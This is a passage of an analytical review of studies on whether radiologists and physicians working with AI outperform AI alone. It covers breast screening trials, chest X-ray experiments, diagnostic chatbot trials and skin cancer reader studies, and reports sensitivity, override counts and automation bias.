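| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI and radiologist | 89.8% | 94.4% |

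This is synergy on both measures, from a division of labour like the one in Hemmer's image experiment, but it is weaker evidence than a trial. The test counted only cancers the screening programme had found, so the AI got no credit for cancers the human readers had missed. The AI was also the weaker partner at the threshold used, a situation in which the meta-analyses found synergy more often.

MASAI itself may later provide a better comparison. Lång told Allegretto that her team is running the same AI on the control group's exams to study how the AI influences radiologists. The resulting scores could also show roughly how many of that group's cancers AI alone would have flagged at a given recall rate.

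The newest large trial will not settle whether human-AI teams beat AI alone, because it keeps a human as the first reader. It tests AI as a replacement for the second reader, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in November that the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

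### Whether a radiologist has to read every exam

Hernström and colleagues argue that radiologists must make the final decision if false positives are to stay low. The AI gave 7.2% of exams its top score, but radiologists recalled only 2.1% of women. They recalled just 38.9% even of those with the very highest scores, whom they had instructions to recall unless the finding was obviously false.

These figures show that recalling everyone with a score of 10 would be a bad policy, but not that radiologists choose better than AI could. An AI working alone could match the trial's recall rate by recalling only the top-scoring 2.1%, and MASAI did not test whether the radiologists found more cancers than this rule would have. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still reads each exam. This fairly describes what the trial tested, but it is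 not evidence that the remaining radiologist is necessary.

The argument about false positives also applies mainly to high-scoring exams. In PRAIM, human reading of low-risk exams seems to have added many false positives and few cancers. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose exams the AI had tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. In the terms used earlier, that is 20 helpful overrides and 1,885 harmful ones, or about 94 false alarms per cancer, compared with about 6 across the whole AI group. These counts alone do not show whether the overrides were worthwhile, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall. But Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the exams tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower.

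AITIC tried this in practice, with the same version of Transpara as MASAI. The AI cleared 19,917 exams with scores of 1 to 7. Ordinary double reading found 11 cancers among them, about one for every 1,800 exams. It also found 13 cancers that the AI-supported procedure missed in exams that radiologists had read with AI's help. The AI-supported procedure missed these 24 cancers but found 54 that double reading missed. The rise in recalls cannot have come from the cleared exams, because the AI could not recall anyone by itself.

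Some objections to leaving exams unread by a radiologist concern acceptance and monitoring more than average accuracy. Wendie Berg, a US breast radiologist, told Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, that neither patients nor doctors are ready to accept AI readings without a radiologist's oversight. In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the AITIC researchers call for automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI before programmes adopt their procedure. The NHS study shows why monitoring is needed. Its researchers had to reset the threshold of Google's system when they moved it from past mammograms to current ones at 12 sites, because the data differed. If a similar change made AI clear too many exams and no radiologist read them, the first sign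 might be a rise in interval cancers months or years later.

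## How radiologists treat mammograms that AI flags

The large screening trials could not show what radiologists add to AI, because none of them measured the AI by itself. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which AI replaced one reader, comes closer because it recorded what the AI flagged, what each radiologist flagged, and what a panel of radiologists decided about every flagged exam. Its results, and those of a 2026 NHS study, suggest that radiologists often dismiss correct flags from AI. In experiments designed around AI errors, however, radiologists who followed the AI made mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

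### Three readers in Stockholm

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) covers 55,581 women screened at one Stockholm hospital between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI system made by the South Korean company Lunit each read every exam without seeing the others' assessments. If any of the three flagged an exam, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. They could see the AI's score and marks and knew which readers had flagged the exam.

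Dembrower and colleagues had a record of all three readings, so they could work out what the hospital would have found with different combinations of first readers.

| First readers | Exams flagged | Women recalled by the panel | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

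With AI as the only first reader, the hospital would have found four fewer cancers than with two radiologists, a difference well within chance, and recalled 47% fewer women. This arrangement is closer to human approval than to AI alone, because the panel still reviewed all 3,162 exams that the AI flagged and dismissed nearly three-quarters of them. If the hospital had recalled every woman whose exam the AI flagged, it would have recalled 5.7% of women instead of 1.5%. The panel also knew what two radiologists had made of each exam, which it would not know if only the AI read first.

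In the table, screening with a radiologist as first reader alongside the AI found 15 more cancers than screening with the AI alone, but the panel also recalled another 680 women who turned out not to have cancer, about 45 for each extra cancer. The exams that the AI flagged led to only 2.5 such recalls per cancer.

### Flags from AI and flags from colleagues

The panel recalled a smaller share of women when only the AI had flagged their exams than when only one radiologist had. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) compares what happened to exams according to who had flagged them. The panel recalled 86 of the 1,886 women whose exams only the AI had flagged, and 22% of those 86 had cancer. It recalled 263 of the 1,858 whose exams only one radiologist had flagged, and 3.4% of those 263 had cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography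 AI software?* gives the percentages for the other combinations of flags. The last column below multiplies the recall rate by the share of recalled women who had cancer.

| Who flagged the exam | Recalled | Had cancer, of those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
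| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

In the top two rows, only one of the three readers flagged the exam. The panel recalled women three times as often when that reader was a radiologist as when it was the AI, although the AI's flags led to twice as many cancer diagnoses per flagged exam. If the panel had given each reader's opinion equal weight, it would have recalled similar shares of both groups. The panel also recalled more women when two radiologists flagged the exam and the AI did not than when the AI and one radiologist flagged it, although cancer was about seven times as likely to be found in the second group.

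This suggests under-reliance on the AI but doesn't prove it. The 22% covers only the flags the panel recalled, and a panel that recalls only the most convincing AI flags will have a high success rate regardless of how many cancers it dismisses. The panel dismissed about 1,800 exams that only the AI had flagged. If none of those women had cancer, the panel was right to dismiss them all. If 61 of them did, the dismissed flags were as likely to be cancers as the single-radiologist flags that the panel recalled, and the panel was applying a stricter standard to the AI. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that the low recall rate may reflect fainter signs in the images rather than mistrust of the AI.

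Following up the women whose exams the panel dismissed would help settle this, since some missed cancers would appear as interval cancers. In 2023 the team planned a 23-month follow-up that would include these exams. The analysis was still pending in March 2025, and the team does not appear to have published it as of December 2026.

Evidence from elsewhere gives the panel some support. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes the GEMINI study, in which AI flagged 1,345 exams for an additional human review. The reviewers recalled 55 women (4.1%), of whom 11 (20%) had cancer, and both proportions are almost the same as in Stockholm. The reviewers dismissed more than half of the flags after looking at the woman's earlier mammograms. In a simulation, a stricter AI threshold removed 449 of the 1,345 flags and lost only one of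 the 11 cancers, so many of the flags were probably weak. However, GEMINI's counts, like ScreenTrustCAD's, leave out any cancers that the reviewers dismissed.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested whether radiologists treat a reading differently when they know it came from AI. Four radiologists reviewed exams from 220 women after a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist. The researchers randomised who did the first reading and whether the reviewer was told. Reviewers corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew the source and 13.6% when they didn't. When they knew, they were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong reading from AI as an equally wrong one from a colleague.

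Reviewers also dismissed 13 correct AI flags, but no correct flags from radiologists. Seven of the dismissals came from reviewers who knew the flag was the AI's, and six from reviewers who did not. If distrust of AI had been the cause, most should have come from those who knew. The cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, so faint signs are a plausible explanation, though 13 cases are too few to rule out distrust.

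### What arbitration did to the AI's flags

The NHS study of Google's system provides more evidence about dismissed flags because it followed women for 39 months. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the AI flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers in the first part of the study, which compared it with the first human reader. The researchers calculated that replacing the second human reader with the AI would raise cancer detection by 18% to 20% before arbitration.

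The second part tested whether the gain would remain after arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past exams from 45,602 women at two London screening centres. In one arm they kept both human readers' original decisions, and in the other they replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the 8,732 cases that required it under the centres' rules. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall. The pairs saw the images, any earlier mammograms, the first reader's notes and, in the AI arm, the areas that the AI had marked. Their decisions did not affect the women's care.

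| | Two human readers, before and after arbitration | One human reader and AI, before and after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for cancers originally found at screening | 100.0% and 92.6% | 99.1% and 92.3% |
| Sensitivity for interval cancers | 15.4% and 5.9% | 32.4% and 8.8% |
| Sensitivity for cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% and 5.5% | 34.0% and 8.1% |
| Sensitivity for all cancers | 55.7% and 48.0% | 65.4% and 49.2% |
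| Specificity | 91.3% and 96.5% | 88.2% and 96.8% |

The AI arm was non-inferior to two human readers on both sensitivity and specificity, within a margin of five percentage points, and needed 46% fewer human readings. Arbitrations rose by 53%, but Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by about 40%. The programme did not achieve earlier diagnosis. The AI arm was almost ten points more sensitive than the human arm before arbitration but only 1.2 points more sensitive afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

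### Counting the overrides

Warren and colleagues report that arbitrators overruled the AI's flag for 93 women who had cancer (harmful overrides) and for 2,307 of the 3,124 flagged women who did not (helpful overrides). A full account also needs the cases in which the AI cleared a woman but the first reader flagged her, because arbitrators could overrule the AI there too by recalling her. Those cases can be estimated from the percentages in the paper.

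| | AI alone right | Helpful overrides | Harmful overrides | Team right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 723 women with cancer | 437 | 12 (estimated) | 93 | 356 |
| 44,879 women without cancer | 41,755 | 2,307 | About 600 (estimated) | About 43,450 |

Helpful overrides outnumbered harmful ones by more than three to one, so the team gave more correct answers than the AI alone. But nearly all of the gain came from avoiding false alarms. Compared with recalling every woman the AI flagged, the team recalled about 1,700 fewer women without cancer and found 81 fewer cancers, or one fewer cancer found for every 21 false alarms avoided. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a late diagnosis is than an unnecessary recall.

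As in MASAI, the AI alone might have achieved a similar tradeoff with a higher threshold for flagging mammograms. The override counts come from only one threshold, so they cannot show whether the arbitrators chose better than the AI would have at a higher one.

Some of the 93 harmful overrides were also less harmful than they sound. Only 13 were cancers that the original readers had found at screening. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening, three years later. For 84 of the 93 women, experts had marked where the cancer was or would later appear, and in 36 of them the AI had marked somewhere else. A recall might still have led to the cancer, or doctors might have investigated the wrong spot and sent the woman home. Since the AI flagged about 7% of healthy women, it would have flagged around 26 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers by coincidence.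 It flagged 105, so coincidence accounts for about a quarter of these early detections.

The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. They had reasons to be sceptical. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the AI could not take into account, and an area that has looked the same for years is less worrying than a new one. The AI also marked an average of 1.27 places without cancer per woman in these cases, compared with 0.12 among women without cancer. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the system, the second-lowest of five options.

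*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own account of the study, concludes that researchers should work on building experts' trust and making the AI's results easier to explain. With more trust, the arbitrators would have caught more of the cancers, particularly the 24 in which the AI marked the right place and nothing else. But they could not tell which flags those were, and trusting every flag would have brought back the 2,307 false alarms. Better use of earlier mammograms might well help more, because it would improve the flags themselves.

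### When the AI is wrong

In these studies, radiologists made the final decision on suspicious exams and often overruled the AI. Experiments on automation bias measure how many readers follow the AI when it is wrong.

In the best-known study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they were told came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

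| Radiologists' experience | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group resisted wrong suggestions better, but still graded fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. The size of the drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the experiment had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI, so some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to grade anyway. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how they work with a real product.

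The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 test mammograms, so copying every one would have scored 70%. If the percentages in the table apply to those 40, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62% and the very experienced about 71%. The inexperienced radiologists made most of their mistakes on mammograms with wrong suggestions, but they did worse than the supposed AI alone because they also rejected correct ones. On average, each corrected between two and three wrong suggestions and rejected between five and six correct ones.

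A newer experiment used a commercial AI system and did include unaided reading. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 10 NHS screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed the exams first without AI and six weeks later with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported the full results in July 2026. The final set had 60 exams, including 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 false alarms.

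On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity dropped from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With AI, they also fixed on points in the image less often (0.44 times per second instead of 0.47), and each fixation was shorter (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). The researchers take this as a sign of automation bias, with readers examining an image less closely when the AI has marked nothing suspicious. The changes in eye movement are statistically significant, but at about 6% and 4% they are small compared with the loss of nearly half the readers' sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

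False alarms from the AI did not mislead the readers in the same way. On exams with those false alarms, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI. One likely reason is that the system showed every mark scoring at least 10 out of 100, along with its score, and a low score may have reassured the readers. In one published example, the AI marked three areas and scored them 35, 35 and 10. Six of the 10 readers raised a false alarm without AI, and only two did with it.

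In these results, the team compares poorly with the human alone, but not with the AI alone. Readers using the AI still found 39% of the 14 cancers it missed, all of which would have gone undetected if the AI had worked alone. The AI was also wrong on 28 of the 60 exams, far more often than in ordinary screening. AI support can look much better when more of its output is correct. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking study, radiologists read 150 exams and were better at telling cancers from healthy breasts with AI than without it.

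### All three arms on the same exams

One reader study allows a comparison of radiologists alone, AI alone and radiologists using AI on the same mammograms. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists double-read exams from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, and settled any flagged exam by discussion. The radiologists did this first without AI and again at least six weeks later with Lunit's system, which ScreenTrustCAD also used.

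| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct, out of 758 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 562 |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 610 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 625 |

On both measures, the team scored between the radiologists and the AI. It gave more correct answers than the radiologists alone but fewer than the AI alone, which is augmentation without synergy. Compared with their unaided readings, the radiologists using AI found 16 more cancers but missed 39 that they had previously found.

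The ranking depends on the unusual sample. The radiologists who originally screened these women had a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 61%. They had information that the study radiologists lacked, and they were screening a population where cancer is rare, which makes people less inclined to flag anything. A panel with a specificity of 67% would recall a third of healthy women, so there were many false alarms for an AI with a threshold set for ordinary screening to correct.

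After seeing the AI's output, readers in the study changed 168 individual assessments from suspicious to clear and only six from clear to suspicious. Of the 168, 111 were right, but in the other 57 the woman had cancer. The readers may have already been flagging so many exams that the AI had little to add. But radiologists leaned towards clearing exams elsewhere too. In Stockholm, the panel dismissed most of the AI's unsupported flags. In the eye-tracking experiment, readers missed more of the cancers that the AI had missed and raised fewer false alarms on the exams it had wrongly marked.

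AI can also make radiologists more suspicious. In Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow the AI when its suggested rating was too high. The Stockholm panel recalled 4.6% of the exams that only the AI had flagged, while radiologists in the German PRAIM study changed their assessment after a much larger share of the AI's safety-net alerts. PRAIM's alerts appeared only for the most suspicious exams, whereas the Stockholm panel received every exam above a lower threshold and knew that two colleagues had already found nothing. Radiologists may be willing to act on an AI's alarms when they are few and usually worth checking.

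## Doctors with AI against AI alone in chest X-rays and written cases

The mammography studies recorded how often radiologists overrule AI, but not how much weight they should have given it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) estimated both in an experiment on chest X-rays. AI predictions did not make the 227 radiologists more accurate on average, although the AI alone outperformed most of them.

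### How the experiment worked

The radiologists assessed X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's healthcare system. They always saw the image, and the researchers separately varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Radiologists normally have this history, but the AI did not use it. The history can matter a great deal because a patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough, for example, makes pneumonia more likely.

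The AI was CheXpert, a research model from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimated the probability that each possible finding was present. Before starting, the radiologists read about its past performance and studied 50 example patients with its predictions. They then gave their own probability for each finding and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats, and 35 assessed 50 patients first without AI and then with it. The results from these two smaller groups show how the AI's prediction changed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient.

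Many chest findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used expert opinion as the reference standard. Five experienced chest radiologists assessed every patient using both the image and the history, and a finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with these experts.

### What the AI and the history added

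The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (something other than air filling part of the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. AUC is the probability that a reader gives a higher score to a random patient with the finding than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

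This ranking depends heavily on whose opinion sets the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues built the standard from the participants' own readings, the AI outranked only 43% to 48% of them. The two groups of doctors could disagree widely, with 19% of the patients having an abnormal X-ray by the experts' standard and 51% by the participants'. The participants' consensus is not obviously the better standard, because they may share habits that make them agree with each other. But the AI's lead over the typical radiologist is less secure than it looks from the 78% figure alone.

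Seeing the clinical history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the expert standard, but seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference. By that standard, most radiologists with AI were therefore probably still less accurate than the AI alone. They did take the AI into account, since the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18% when they saw its predictions. They also took about 4% longer when they had the predictions.

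The average combines gains and losses. Radiologists did better with AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when it gave a middling probability. AI also helped when radiologists were unsure, and hurt when they were already confident that a finding was absent.

In this experiment, radiologists and AI together could have outperformed either alone. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's unaided probability estimate with the AI's had an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's did not. The radiologists lost this advantage when they combined the AI's estimates with their own judgment themselves.

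### Counting the same evidence twice

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how each radiologist's opinion changed. The model uses odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of how likely that evidence is with the finding to how likely it is without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the estimated rule is:

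Log-odds with AI = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × log-odds without AI

A radiologist who combined the two correctly would give both a weight of 1. The low weight on the AI is under-reliance, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. In the model that best fitted their answers, the radiologists also made a second error by treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

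Suppose, for example, that 200 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow in 80% of the patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without, which is 160 patients in each group, so a patient with a shadow has a 50% chance of pneumonia. Now suppose an equally accurate AI also flags one of these patients. The table shows how many patients both would flag.

| | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Chance of pneumonia if both flag |
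|---|---|---|---|
| AI's errors are unrelated to the radiologist's | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| AI flags exactly the same patients | 160 | 160 | 50% |

A radiologist who assumes that the errors are unrelated will be 80% sure in both situations. But in the second, the AI has reacted to the same shadow as the radiologist, so its flag adds no new evidence and the radiologist should still be only 50% sure.

With the weights from the experiment, the same radiologist would report 59%. That is too low if the AI's errors are unrelated to the radiologist's and too high if they are identical. Giving the AI too little weight partly offsets the mistake of counting the same evidence twice. Persuading radiologists to trust AI more, as Google's researchers proposed for mammography, could therefore make them less accurate unless they also learn when the AI adds new evidence.

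Double counting can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. On average, about 15% of patients had each of the two main findings, so an AI probability of 30% looks like evidence that the finding is present. Suppose a radiologist has already put the probability at 60%, and only half of the patients with this combination of scores have the finding. The radiologist should lower their estimate to 50%, but with the estimated weights, treating the AI's prediction as independent raises it to 64%. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the real radiologists raised their estimates on average, although combining the information correctly would have lowered them.

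By the model's estimate, radiologists moved in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments and ended up 4.2 percentage points further from the standard. In another 25.1%, they moved in the right direction without going too far and ended up 9.5 points closer. In the remaining 52.4%, they moved in the right direction but possibly too far, and ended up 3.2 points further away. Weighted by frequency, the gains and losses nearly cancel.

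Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this modelling, so the weights are less certain than the comparison of average performance. But under-reliance alone would not explain the results well, because a radiologist whose only mistake was giving too little weight to the AI's new evidence would still gain something from it.

### Dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate whether the AI, a radiologist or a radiologist with AI should decide it. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding.

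Few cases went to a radiologist using AI. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its prediction helped radiologists, but the AI alone was more accurate and took none of their time. When the AI was unsure, radiologists were more accurate than the AI and generally did better without seeing its prediction.

How many cases go to radiologists depends on the cost of missing a finding. For airspace opacity, the AI would decide almost every case if a miss cost less than $100. If a miss were very expensive, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, mostly without AI. The most accurate division of cases would make fewer errors than radiologists alone and save about half the cost of their time. It would also beat the AI alone, so it would count as synergy, in line with the better pooled results for teams that divide the work. But no radiologist worked under this arrangement in the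 experiment.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the recommendation from the errors they had measured, so it does not rely on the model of belief updating. It assumes that radiologists will continue to use AI as they did in the experiment. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI.

Practice might change how doctors use AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Across more than 100,000 scans, the share of AI-flagged clots that radiologists rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. They came to rely on the AI more, but that is an improvement only if the flags they stopped rejecting were correct. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too coarse a measure to show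 whether the radiologists' decisions improved.

The share of cases that should go to the AI alone also depends on the reference standard. By the participants' own standard, the AI was only about as accurate as the typical radiologist. If that is right, fewer cases should probably go to the AI alone. More might go to an AI that could also read the clinical history, since the history was part of what the radiologists contributed.

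The calculation treats one finding at a time, but the AI's decision about the lungs saves little time if a radiologist still has to open the X-ray to check the heart. Radiologists may also read cases differently if they know they receive only the ones the AI was unsure about.

### Which radiologists benefit

Another way to improve the team would be to give AI only to the radiologists it helps. In Agarwal's experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with AI on the two main findings. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for ways to predict who would benefit, using 140 radiologists from that experiment and 15 findings. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools were not reliable predictors.

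Radiologists' skill, measured by their errors without AI, also didn't predict how much they gained from it. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another to avoid bias from regression to the mean. A radiologist who happens to read some X-rays badly will usually do better on the next attempt, with or without AI, so using the same patients for both measurements would have made weaker radiologists seem to gain more from AI.

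The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered more. Radiologists' average error shrank by 0.7 percentage points when the prediction was within 20 points of the expert standard, but grew by 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points off. Such large AI errors were very rare, but the radiologists evidently failed to recognise many of them.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence more closely matched their accuracy, gained more from AI. Among equally calibrated radiologists, the less accurate gained more. A plausible reason for the first result is that people who know how often they are wrong are better at deciding when to take advice. However, neither association was statistically significant in a subset of 140 radiologists,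 so calibration is not yet a dependable way to choose who should get AI.

Martin also found that average accuracy across the 15 findings was 90.6% with AI and 90.1% without it. Most of the findings were rare, so marking every one as absent would have scored higher still.

### Doctors and chatbots on written cases

Written cases allow a similar comparison for diagnosis as a whole, because the doctor reads about a patient's symptoms, examination and test results, suggests possible diagnoses, and decides what to do next. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved 50 US physicians in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, along with their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients.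 Graders who did not know who had written each answer scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Access to GPT-4 made little difference, but GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either group. This became a popular example of doctors failing to benefit from a better AI. Proposed explanations include poor prompting and doctors dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test any of these explanations.

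In a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to help doctors and AI work together better. They gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the doctor's, point out disagreements and comment on both. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion first, and others answered by themselves before consulting it. The trial used the same cases and scoring system as the earlier one.

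| | Goh and colleagues (median score) | Everett and colleagues (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with AI | 76% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if it went second |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% or 90% |

Everett and colleagues give the AI's score as 90% in their abstract and 87% in their results. Doctors in this newer trial did clearly better with AI than without it (augmentation), unlike those in the earlier one. But as in the earlier trial, they did not outscore the AI alone, whichever figure is used. The AI's lead of 2 to 8 points was not statistically significant, but with only 30 AI answers to compare, this does not show that doctors with AI matched it.

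The cause of the improvement is unclear. Besides the new instructions, the researchers showed doctors how to paste the whole case into the system, which doctors in the first trial did not necessarily do. The second trial's "without AI" score also comes from the first answers of doctors who then consulted the AI, so part of their gain could come from looking at the case again. Still, after they consulted the AI, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

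When doctors answered first, the AI appeared from the transcripts to rely on their answers, even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case independently before considering them. A doctor who treats the AI's agreement as confirmation is counting their own opinion twice, much as the radiologists did with the X-ray image. Having the AI go first avoids this, although the doctor may then rely on the AI.

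The AI led in both trials, but both used the same six cases, and its lead in the first comes from only three runs of the model. The scoring may also favour AI because it rewards full lists of supporting and opposing evidence, which a chatbot can write faster than a doctor who has an hour for six cases. Goh and colleagues warned against concluding that AI should diagnose patients without a doctor, partly because human clinicians had already gathered and summarised the information.

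### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In Microsoft's more recent study, published in *Science* in October 2026, the AI had to gather its own information. The system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI agents as a panel that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and debates the diagnosis. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives the results. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 22% of the time without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from US emergency departments, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

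The comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors, because the physicians were generalists and hospitals normally send the hardest cases to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. But the gap is far larger than in the chest X-ray experiment, and it held on the emergency cases too.

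The study compared the AI alone with doctors alone, but its published results include no group of doctors using MAI-DxO, which is the opposite gap from the breast screening trials. According to Medical Economics, physicians in an earlier version of the study had to work without AI tools. Microsoft nevertheless describes the system as helping medical staff reach a diagnosis, a use the comparison did not test.

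Going by these scores, a doctor would find it hard to improve on the AI by overruling it. If the AI's mistakes on the journal cases were unrelated to those of physicians with reference materials, only the AI would be right in about 53 of every 100 cases and only the physician in about 6. The physician would have to reject the AI's wrong answers at nearly nine times the rate at which they rejected its right ones. On the emergency cases, the required ratio would be about four and a half. Both ratios would be higher if the AI and the physicians tended to fail on the same difficult cases. A doctor could still help in other ways, such as by noticing something about a real patient that the AI had not asked about. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could test this if it includes doctors working with the system as well as the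 system alone.

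## Skin cancer diagnosis with correct and misleading AI advice

Researchers have tested AI support for skin cancer diagnosis on people ranging from medical students to senior dermatologists, so these studies can help show how experience affects human-AI teams. In some experiments, they deliberately gave wrong advice to see who would follow it. Clinicians generally do better with AI than without it, and the least experienced improve most. But in four studies that also measured the AI alone, the average clinician using AI did no better than the AI.

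### The usual reader study

In a typical reader study, clinicians look at photographs of moles and other skin lesions and choose a diagnosis, first without AI and then with it. Many of the photographs are taken through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that shows structures beneath the skin's surface. The correct diagnosis usually comes from a biopsy, though for lesions that look harmless, researchers often accept expert agreement or a long period without change. Since each clinician normally sees each photograph twice, researchers can count how often the AI's advice turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the reverse.

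*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies with 67,700 diagnostic evaluations and pooled the results of 10 of them.

| Clinicians | Sensitivity, without and with AI | Specificity, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.8% and 81.1% | 81.5% and 86.1% |
| Dermatologists | 81.8% and 86.5% | 79.2% and 87.2% |
| Residents and interns | 77.8% and 85.4% | 80.1% and 87.6% |
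| Other medical professionals | 66.3% and 79.3% | 70.1% and 80.9% |

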